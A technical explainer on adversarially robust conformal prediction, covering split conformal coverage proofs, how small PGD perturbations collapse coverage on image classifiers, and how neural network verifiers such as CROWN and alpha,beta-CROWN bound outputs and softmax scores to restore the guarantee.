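# Adversarially robust conformal prediction with neural network verification

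## Conformal prediction and why small input changes break its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of answers containing the true one with a chosen probability. An image classifier that normally returns one label would instead return a list, such as "cat" alone for a clear photograph and "cat, fox, dog" for a blurred one. If the user chooses 90%, the list contains the right label at least 90% of the time over many photographs. When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the output is an interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the method to papers that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators published in 1998 and 1999.

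The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and any data distribution, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples used for calibration. Deliberately altering inputs, even by amounts too small to see, breaks this condition, and most of the prediction sets can then miss the true answer. Adversarially robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets to restore the guarantee. Some methods do this with neural network verifiers, programs that prove bounds on a network's outputs for every input within a set distance of a given input.

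### How the sets come about

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It uses one set of labelled data to train the model and a calibration set, n labelled examples held out from training, to measure how wrong the model tends to be.

A classifier's last layer usually outputs one number per label, and these numbers are positive and sum to one. They look like probabilities, but nothing guarantees that a label with 0.9 next to it is right nine times in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore treat them as a rough indication of uncertainty, which the calibration set then corrects. The correction works through a nonconformity score S(x, y), a number that measures how badly the answer y fits the model's output on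 the input x. For classification the simplest choice is

S(x, y) = 1 − (the model's predicted probability of y given x).

A score near 0 means the model assigns nearly all its probability to y, and a score near 1 means it assigns almost none. Other scores exist, and regression requires a different one.

The user picks an error rate α, say 0.1 for 90% coverage, and computes the score of the true label for each calibration example. After sorting these n scores from lowest to highest, the user takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold q. For a new input x, the prediction set holds every label that scores no worse:

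C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ q}.

Suppose there are 500 calibration examples and α is 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so q is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. The set can then hold up to five labels, or none if every probability is below 0.2. With very few calibration examples, the rank can exceed n, and the convention is then to set q to infinity and return every label. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine examples.

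### Why coverage is at least 1−α

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the true answer at the test input. Training fixes the model, and therefore the score function, before calibration begins, so the same function applies to all n+1 examples. If the examples are exchangeable, so are their scores. Assuming no ties, the test score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1.

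Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most q, the kth lowest calibration score. Without ties, this means Sₙ₊₁ is among the k lowest of all n+1 scores, which has probability k/(n+1). Ties can only raise the probability of coverage. Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), coverage is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so without ties coverage is only slightly above the target. In the example above, it is 451/501, or 90.02%.

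This argument holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model gives high calibration scores, which lead to a high threshold and large prediction sets.

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over both the calibration data and the test input. This average can hide poor coverage for some groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Coverage of at least 90% for each particular input would be far more useful, but no method can guarantee it in the most general case. Coverage also varies with the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the long-run coverage from any one calibration set is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

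### What an attacker changes

Neural networks are sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their inputs. The literature models this with an attacker who may move a test input x to any point x̃ in a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x:

B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The number ε is the greatest distance by which the attacker can move the input. The shape of the ball depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates (for an image, all pixel values), and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The change is assumed to be too small to alter the true answer, so a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. The calibration data stay clean. Attacks on the calibration data are a separate problem, addressed by methods that verify those data.

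An attacker usually tries to change an ordinary classifier's predicted label. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) points out that an attacker of conformal prediction tries to push the true label out of the set instead. With a threshold of 0.8, lowering the true label's probability from 0.6 to 0.19 is enough.

The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that the test score is exchangeable with the calibration scores. This assumption fails under attack because the calibration scores come from unmodified inputs, while the test score S(x̃, y) comes from an input chosen to make that score high. The test score's rank is then no longer equally likely to be any value from 1 to n+1. The rest of the procedure runs as before, without any warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

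*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, expresses the loss of coverage in terms of two probabilities. Let F_clean(s) be the probability that the true label's score is at most s on clean inputs, and F_adv(s) the same probability on attacked inputs. Calibration sets the threshold q so that F_clean(q) is roughly 1−α, but coverage under attack is F_adv(q), and nothing in the procedure keeps the two close. If the attack can drive the true label's probability to nearly zero on every input, coverage also goes to zero.

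### How far coverage fell in the first experiments

The original demonstration is in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* by Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), first released in 2021. The researchers tested ResNets, a common type of image network, on three standard collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger images in 1,000 classes. The target coverage was 90%. They split the images not used for training into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated the experiment over 50 random splits.

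They attacked the test half with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that makes the model more wrong and moves the input back into a ball around the original whenever it leaves. The ball's ℓ2 radius was 0.125 for the two CIFAR sets and 0.25 for ImageNet. Both are small. A change of 0.125 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image moves each value by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

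| Data set | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 26.70% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

The same procedure reached its 90% coverage target on clean test images, so the attack accounts for the whole drop. The coverage figures are for the score 1 − (predicted probability). On CIFAR-10, coverage under attack is almost the same as accuracy under attack, which suggests that the sets mostly held a single label and gave no more protection than the top prediction alone. On the two harder datasets, the sets are larger and include some true labels that the top prediction misses, but far too few to reach 90% coverage.

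Coverage can fall sharply even when a classifier stays fairly accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, a second type of network, VGG-19, still classified 54.96% of attacked images correctly, but its coverage fell to about 30%. The likely explanation is that the network was right on 93.1% of clean images, more than the 90% coverage target required, so its threshold admitted only labels with a high probability. The attack could then push the true label's probability below the threshold while keeping it higher than any other label's, which left the prediction set empty.

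*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) calibrates on clean CIFAR-10 images, attacks the test images with PGD over a range of budgets, and again finds that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee.

These experiments show that the guarantee fails, but not how far coverage can fall. PGD searches for a damaging input and may miss the worst one, so the measured coverage is only an upper bound on worst-case coverage. For the same reason, a defence that withstands PGD may still fail against a stronger attack.

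Statisticians have versions of conformal prediction for data that change after calibration, and Gendler and colleagues tried one on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The method, from a 2020 paper by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues, estimates from the available data how much the scores might shift and raises the threshold to match. But the calibration data are clean, so they contain no information about what an attacker will do. Coverage stayed below the 90% target when the classifier had trained on clean images or with light random noise. It reached the target when the classifier had trained with heavier noise, but without any proof that it would.

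### Robust coverage

What is needed is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does within the budget. A method that outputs sets C_ε has robust coverage if

P[Y ∈ C_ε(X̃)] ≥ 1−α for every X̃ that always lies in B_ε(X),

where X is the clean test input, Y its true answer, and (X, Y) is exchangeable with the calibration data. This is the form that Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use. They let X̃ be any random point in the ball, and this matters, because the attacker can then choose a different perturbation for each image after looking at the image, its label and the model. Put another way, for at least a fraction 1−α of test examples, on average, the true answer has to be in the set at every point of the ball at once. Robust coverage is still marginal coverage, and a method can have it while failing group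 B completely.

All the methods that follow restore the guarantee by replacing a score with a proved bound on that score over the ball. Suppose the defender can compute, for an input x̃ and a candidate answer y, a number s_low(x̃, y) that is no higher than S(x′, y) for any x′ in B_ε(x̃). The defender keeps the ordinary threshold q and includes y in the set whenever s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q. The defender sees only x̃, not the clean input x. But if x̃ is within ε of x, then x lies in B_ε(x̃), so s_low(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y). Any answer in the ordinary set at the clean input is therefore also in the new set at the attacked one. Ordinary coverage is at least 1−α, so the new coverage is too.

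The bound can also be applied to the calibration scores instead of the test scores. This method computes a proved upper bound on each calibration score over the ball around its input, sets the threshold from these bounds, and uses plain scores at test time. A theorem in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) covers both uses. Neither depends on how the bound is obtained. Gendler and colleagues obtained theirs by averaging the score over random noise, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) was the first to use a neural network verifier.

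### Why set size is the measure of success

Validity alone is easy to achieve. The score 1 − (predicted probability) is never below 0, so 0 is a correct lower bound on it for every input, label and budget. Using that bound puts every label in every set, which gives 100% coverage under any attack but tells the user nothing. Jeary and colleagues warn against such trivial sets, and sets close to trivial do occur in practice. When Gendler and colleagues applied their own method to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without added noise, the sets were valid but held 9 of the 10 labels on average. A method that ignores the image can match that average by returning all ten labels with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise, and its coverage is exactly 90% under any attack.

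The comparison between methods is mostly about efficiency, meaning how small the sets are at a given guarantee, and that depends on how close the proved bounds come to the true extremes of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that good sets should also be small on easy inputs and large on hard ones, which an average size can conceal. Robustness also makes sets larger even when no one attacks. On clean images, Gendler and colleagues' robust sets were larger than the ordinary sets and covered the true label more often than the 90% they aimed for.

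## How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

To bound a score over a perturbation ball, a defender first has to bound the network's outputs there. Let f_k(x) be the kth output, for example the number a classifier gives to label k. For an input x and a budget ε, the verifier's task is to find numbers L_k and U_k such that

L_k ≤ f_k(x′) ≤ U_k for every x′ in B_ε(x).

An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on a network's maximum output over the perturbation ball, because it may miss the worst point. If PGD finds an output of 1.9 and a verifier proves that the output never exceeds 2.25, the true maximum is between 1.9 and 2.25.

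A verifier is sound if its bounds always hold, even when they are looser than the true extremes. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds the extremes exactly. The theorems of Jeary and colleagues require only soundness, because looser bounds make the prediction sets larger without weakening the coverage guarantee.

### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

Much of the research on verification concerns networks that use the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer of such a network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each, and applies a ReLU to each result. The input to a ReLU is called its pre-activation.

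Over a given ball, a ReLU is active if its pre-activation is never negative, and then it passes its input on unchanged. It is inactive if its pre-activation is never positive, and then its output is always zero. In both cases it behaves as a linear function. A ReLU is unstable if its pre-activation takes both signs within the ball, and then it is not linear there. Fixing the state of every unstable ReLU would make the network linear and therefore easy to maximise, but k unstable ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of states.

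Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A small construction shows why. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "p or q or not r", all of which have to hold at once. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-hard problem. Now treat each variable as a network input between 0 and 1, so that the input region is an ℓ∞ ball with centre (½, …, ½) and budget ½. For the clause above, the expression

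1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

never exceeds 1, and when the inputs are all 0 or 1 it equals 1 exactly if the clause holds. For each variable p, add the term ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p), which reaches its maximum of ½ only when p is 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and its maximum is m + n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A program that found exact maxima quickly for every network would also solve every such formula quickly.

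Complete verifiers exist, but their running time is exponential in the worst case. Reluplex, an early one, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). Faster methods give up exactness and aim for sound bounds that are close enough to the exact ones.

### Interval propagation

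A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the ball has centre (1, 0) and radius 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The two pre-activations are t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The true maximum of z is 2, attained at (1, 1). When both ReLUs are active, z = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at most 2. When t₂ is negative, x₁ < x₂ ≤ 1, so x₁ + x₂ is below 2, and z is at most the larger of x₁ + x₂ and zero. The minimum is −2, because flipping the sign of x₂ swaps the two ReLUs and reverses the sign of z, while the ball stays the same. By the same symmetry, each lower bound given below is the negative of the corresponding upper bound.

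Interval propagation, the simplest sound method, replaces each number in the network with a range and passes the ranges forward layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the result as a box that contains every output the network can produce on the ball. In the example, t₁ and t₂ both range from −1 to 3, so both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 3. The largest difference these ranges allow is 3 − 0, so the bound is z ≤ 3.

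This bound is too high because interval arithmetic ignores how the two values depend on each other. It combines the best case for each ReLU, although no single input produces both. ReLU(t₁) equals 3 only at the input (2, 1), where t₂ is 1 and z is 2.

### CROWN: straight lines in place of ReLUs

CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a pre-activation t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

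a·t ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be chosen. Active and inactive ReLUs are linear, so they need no approximation.

Zhang and colleagues set the lower slope a to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The area is a·l²/2 + (1 − a)·u²/2, which changes linearly with a, so the smallest value is always at one of the two ends. (The documentation of the software library auto_LiRPA, *Bound Options*, words the rule differently, using slope 1 when the upper line's slope is greater than one. That slope, u/(u − l), is always below one for an unstable ReLU, and the rule in the paper amounts to a cut-off of one half.)

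In the example, l = −1 and u = 3 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is 0.75t + 0.75 and the lower slope is 1. An upper bound on z needs the upper line for ReLU(t₁), which z adds, and the lower line for ReLU(t₂), which z subtracts:

z ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.75 − (x₁ − x₂) = −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.75.

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 2.5. CROWN therefore proves z ≤ 2.5, which is 0.5 lower than the upper bound from interval propagation. The bound is tighter because CROWN adds up the coefficients of x₁ before looking for the worst input, so most of the dependence on x₁ cancels.

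In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this substitution from the output back to the input. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer's values. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are linear functions of the layer before, so CROWN can multiply the weights through and move back another layer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare this pass to backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, except that CROWN's pass carries linear bounds instead of derivatives.

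The lines for a hidden ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier needs these bounds before it can start the backward pass. CROWN computes them layer by layer, starting with the first, by treating each hidden neuron as an output and running the same procedure on the part of the network before it. A variant that requires less computation uses interval propagation for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final output.

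The method can also bound any weighted sum of outputs in one pass, because the verifier can merge the sum into the last layer. Bounding the difference between two labels' outputs this way can give a tighter bound than subtracting separate bounds, for the same reason that CROWN's bounds are tighter than interval bounds in the example. The method also works for activations other than ReLU. For smooth ones such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords of the curve as the bounding lines.

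### How the norm enters

After the backward pass, the bound is a linear function w·x + c of the input, and the verifier still has to find its maximum over the ball. For a ball with centre x₀ and budget ε, this maximum is

w·x₀ + c + ε‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the largest value that w·δ can take for a perturbation δ of size 1. The minimum has a minus sign before ε.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker can move every coordinate by ε at once, so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For an ℓ1 ball, the attacker does best by moving only the coordinate whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, so the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because the best move of a given Euclidean length is in the direction of w. In the example, the function −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.75 equals 0.5 at the centre, and its coefficients have an ℓ1 norm of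 2, which again gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

The norm also affects the lines, because they depend on the pre-activation ranges, which come from the same formula. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, t₁ and t₂ range over 1 ± √2, about −0.41 to 2.41, and CROWN's bound falls to about 2.07. With an ℓ1 budget of 1, they range from 0 to 2, so both ReLUs are active and CROWN finds the exact maximum, which is 2 for all three balls because each contains the point (1, 1). Jeary and colleagues could cover all three norms with one method because changing the norm requires no new theory.

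### α-CROWN: choosing better slopes

CROWN's rule for the lower slope looks at one ReLU at a time and ignores the effect on the final output. In the example, replacing the slope of 1 with an unspecified a gives

z ≤ (0.75 − a)x₁ + (0.75 + a)x₂ + 0.75.

The maximum over the ball is 3 − a when a is at most 0.75, and 1.5 + a when a is at least 0.75. It is smallest at a = 0.75, where x₁ cancels and the bound is 2.25. At this slope, the area between the lower line and the ReLU is 1.5, three times the area at slope 1, but the bound on the output is tighter.

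Fast-Lin, an older method, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That slope is 0.75 here, so Fast-Lin also gets 2.25 and beats CROWN in this example. But on networks with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. Neither rule is best for every network, which is a reason to search for the slopes instead of fixing them in advance.

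α-CROWN does this search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slope of every unstable ReLU as a variable and adjust all of them by projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the bound and returns any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value. Papers on verification write the slope as α, hence the name, which has nothing to do with the error rate α. Because every slope in the range gives a sound bound, the search can stop at any point and the best bound so far is valid. It usually starts from CROWN's slopes, so in the example it would move from 1 towards 0.75.

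No choice of slope gives less than 2.25 here. Linear programming, which is slower, can use both lower lines (slope 0 and slope 1) at once, and it also gives 2.25. Xu and colleagues explain that, in general, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program when both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than that linear program, because improving the slopes in early layers also narrows the ranges in later ones, which the linear program treats as fixed. By default, auto_LiRPA optimises only the last layer's bounds, so it does not get this improvement.

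### Branch and bound

To get a bound below 2.25, the verifier has to handle the states of the ReLUs separately. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, bounds each one, and takes the highest of the upper bounds. It usually splits on an unstable ReLU, which is active in one case and inactive in the other. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears. The verifier then splits the cases that still have loose bounds, often on the ReLU whose split is estimated to improve the bound most.

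Splitting both ReLUs in the example gives four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | z becomes | Maximum over the whole ball | Maximum within the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₂ − x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | Impossible |

The highest value in the last column is 2, so splitting has brought the bound down to the exact maximum. Plain CROWN, in the column before it, replaces the split ReLUs with linear functions but still maximises over the whole ball, including points that do not belong to the case. Its bound in the second row is 3, worse than without any splitting, and no unstable ReLU remains to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete if its bounding step ignores the split conditions. The case in the last row is impossible, since both pre-activations can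 be negative only if x₁ is negative, but a verifier that ignores the conditions cannot detect this.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem by calling a linear program, which respects the conditions, whenever bound propagation is stuck. A later method, β-CROWN, builds the conditions into the propagation itself. In the second row, t₂ is negative, so x₂ − x₁ is positive, and adding any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound leaves the bound valid:

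z ≤ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁), for any β ≥ 0.

The maximum over the whole ball is 3 with β = 0, but with β = 1 the right-hand side becomes 2x₂ and the maximum is 2. β-CROWN searches for good values of β with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for the slopes.

A verifier can also split the input region. Li and colleagues describe a rule that cuts the input whose coefficient size times width is largest. With CROWN's coefficients of −0.25 and 1.75, the rule selects x₂. After a cut at x₂ = 0, CROWN proves z ≤ 2 on the upper half, where the first ReLU is active, and z ≤ 2/3 on the lower half. One cut is enough here, even with CROWN's original slope rule. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so splitting suits control systems with a few inputs better than images with thousands of pixels.

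Branch and bound is useful even before it finishes, because the highest bound among the current cases is sound at every stage. Wang notes in *Beta-CROWN* that stopping early gives an efficient incomplete verifier.

Jeary and colleagues mistakenly say that α-CROWN "employs a branch-and-bound algorithm" to tighten CROWN's bounds. In Xu and colleagues' paper, slope optimisation is the bounding step, and branch and bound is a separate loop around it. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* documentation likewise defines the alpha-CROWN option as CROWN with optimised relaxation parameters, and the library lists split conditions under β-CROWN, which is off by default. Jeary and colleagues computed their bounds with this library and themselves class α-CROWN as incomplete, so their experiments most likely involved no splitting. Their coverage guarantee is unaffected because the bounds are sound either way, but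 the bounds used for their prediction sets were probably looser than branch and bound could have made them.

### Why the bounds loosen with budget, depth and width

The budget multiplies the dual norm in the last step. It also widens the range of every pre-activation, which makes more ReLUs unstable and moves the upper lines further from the true function. At t = 0, an unstable ReLU outputs zero, but its upper line is at −ul/(u − l), which is 0.75 in the example. For a range from −r to r, this error is r/2, so it grows in proportion to the range.

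The following upper bounds are for the same network and centre with three ℓ∞ budgets:

| ε | Exact maximum | Interval propagation | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.375 |

Up to a budget of 0.5, both ReLUs are active and the two CROWN methods are exact. Beyond that, their error grows with the budget. At a budget of 2, CROWN's bound is looser than the interval propagation bound, because CROWN's lower line has a slope of 1 and falls far below zero when t₂ is negative. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

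Errors compound with depth. A loose range in one layer produces worse lines there, which loosen the ranges in the next layer and make more of its ReLUs unstable. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The network's output ranges from −33 to about 18.9, but interval propagation gives −56 to 32. The upper end of 32 would require both first-layer ReLUs to reach their maxima together, but one needs x₁ = 2 and the other needs x₁ = −2. The lower end of −56 would require one second-layer ReLU to be at 28 and the other at 0, but the values that push the first to 28 would put the second at 14 or more. Backward propagation avoids some of these conflicts but still adds an approximation error at every unstable ReLU it passes.

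Wider layers tend to give looser bounds because these errors add up across a layer. Each unstable ReLU contributes an error scaled by the size of its coefficient in the backward pass, and the final bound adds the worst-case errors together. A single input rarely produces the worst case at hundreds of ReLUs at once, but the linear bounds do not exclude this case. A wide layer also feeds more terms into each pre-activation of the next layer, which tends to widen the ranges there. Branch and bound could remove the errors, but each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. Jeary and colleagues therefore expect that, for large networks, complete methods will be infeasible and incomplete ones will give bounds too loose to be useful.

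### The current α,β-CROWN verifier

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines most of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes the developers' description of that year's version. It computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, optimising the slopes for the hidden layers and the output together. It then uses these bounds in branch and bound, where β-CROWN handles the split conditions. An extension called GenBaB allows splits on activations other than ReLUs.

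The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some combinations of values that the straight-line bounds allow. For smaller networks, it can use mixed integer programming, which represents the state of each unstable ReLU as a 0-or-1 variable and starts from the ranges α-CROWN found.

α,β-CROWN usually answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an output stays positive over the whole region. Li and colleagues describe the typical sequence for control problems. PGD first searches for a counterexample, which would settle the question. If it finds none, the tool runs a single pass of bound propagation, and starts branch and bound only if that is inconclusive. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown". Conformal prediction needs the bounds themselves, which α,β-CROWN can also return.

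The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every intermediate result, so a computed bound can be slightly wrong. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when judging counterexamples very close to the boundary of a property, where two correct implementations of the same network can disagree. Under their rules, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not overturn another tool's proof.

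## From output bounds to score bounds in classification

A classifier's last layer produces one unrestricted number per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If f_k(x) is the logit of label k, the probability of label y is

p_y(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

The methods of the previous section bound logits most easily, because a ReLU network computes its logits using only weighted sums and ReLUs. The score S(x, y) = 1 − p_y(x) depends on a probability, so the defender must then propagate the logit bounds through softmax. This step can give loose score bounds even when the logit bounds are tight.

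### The corner bound

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(f_y) gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k − f_y)).

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that, in this form, the probability of y strictly decreases as any difference f_k − f_y grows. It therefore increases with y's logit and decreases with every other label's logit.

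Suppose a verifier has proved that L_k ≤ f_k(x′) ≤ U_k for every label k and every x′ in the ball around x. Then f_k(x′) − f_y(x′) is at least L_k − U_y, so each exponential in the sum is at least exp(L_k − U_y), and p_y(x′) is at most the value the formula gives with these differences. Subtracting from 1 gives a lower bound on the score:

s_low(x, y) = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(L_k − U_y)).

This is the best case for y, with its own logit at the upper bound and all the others at their lower bounds. The worst case reverses every choice and gives an upper bound on the score:

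s_high(x, y) = 1 − 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(U_k − L_y)).

The logit bounds describe a box with one dimension per label, and each formula evaluates softmax at a corner of that box. No formula can give tighter score bounds from the box alone, because those corners belong to the box. Any looseness comes from the box, which usually contains combinations of logits that no input in the ball produces.

### What the corner costs in the running example

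The two-ReLU network from the previous section becomes a two-label classifier if its logits are f₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With two labels, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the probability of label 1 is sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = f₁ − f₂ as before.

On the ball with centre (1, 0) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the exact range of each logit is 0 to 3. The corner that favours label 1 has f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 0, which gives z = 3, but the true maximum of z is 2. Even a complete verifier therefore gives a loose score bound here if it bounds each logit separately.

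CROWN does worse when it treats the logits separately. Its lower line for the second ReLU falls to −1, so the corner has a difference of 4. Applying CROWN directly to z gives an upper bound of 2.5. The table lists the resulting bounds on the score of label 1. Each pair of score bounds adds up to 1 because the lower bounds on z are the negatives of the upper bounds.

| Method | Upper bound on z | Lower score bound | Upper score bound |
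|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN on each logit | 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Exact bounds on each logit, or interval propagation on z | 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| CROWN on z | 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| α-CROWN on z | 2.25 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| Exact bounds on z | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

Suppose the threshold q is 0.1 and the defender compares it with lower score bounds at the test input. Exact bounds on z exclude label 1 from the set, since 0.119 is above 0.1, but any of the looser bounds include it. The example is symmetric, so the same happens to label 2, and the difference between 2 and 2.25 is enough to change the set from empty to containing both labels.

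With two labels, the sigmoid's flat ends make the differences between the score bounds look small but do not affect which labels are included. The condition s_low ≤ q holds exactly when the upper bound on z is at least log((1 − q)/q), which is about 2.2 for q = 0.1, so inclusion depends on where that bound lies relative to the cut-off. A better verifier cannot exclude a label once the true maximum of z exceeds the cut-off. At a budget of 2, z can reach 4, so the lowest score is 0.018 and both labels belong in the robust set at q = 0.1.

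### Bounding the differences instead

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but a box bounds each logit separately and loses information about those differences. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single value h between 0 and 2, and the two logits are 3h and 2h. The box gives them the ranges 0 to 6 and 0 to 4. These ranges allow a difference of 6, which gives a lower bound of 0.0025 on the score for label 1. The actual difference is h, which is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.119.

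Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, avoid this loss by subtracting the last layer's weights for one label from those for another before they bound anything. Their aim was to prove that a classifier stays unsure about images unlike its training data, which also requires an upper bound on a probability. They used interval propagation up to the last hidden layer and then bounded

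(w_k − w_l)·h + b_k − b_l,

where h is now the vector of last hidden values and w_k and b_k are the weights and constant for label k. Any weight the two labels share cancels. In the running example nothing cancels at this stage, because the two logits come from different ReLUs, and the interval bound stays at 3.

With K labels, bounding each output separately requires 2K bounds. Bounding the differences between outputs requires only K − 1 bounds for the upper score bound of a calibration example, because only the differences involving its true label matter. But lower score bounds for every candidate label at a test input require K(K − 1) bounds, which is 90 for ten labels and 39,800 for 200.

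An exact bound on the logit difference gives the exact score bound when there are two labels. With three or more, the differences may reach their extremes at different inputs, so bounding them separately can give a loose score bound. Suppose the logits are 0, t and −t, and t ranges from −2 to 2 over the ball. Each of the other two logits can fall to −2, so bounding the differences separately gives the first label a probability of at most 1/(1 + 2exp(−2)), or 0.787. But one rises whenever the other falls, and the probability is at most 1/3, reached at t = 0. The lower score bound is therefore 0.213, while the true minimum is 0.667.

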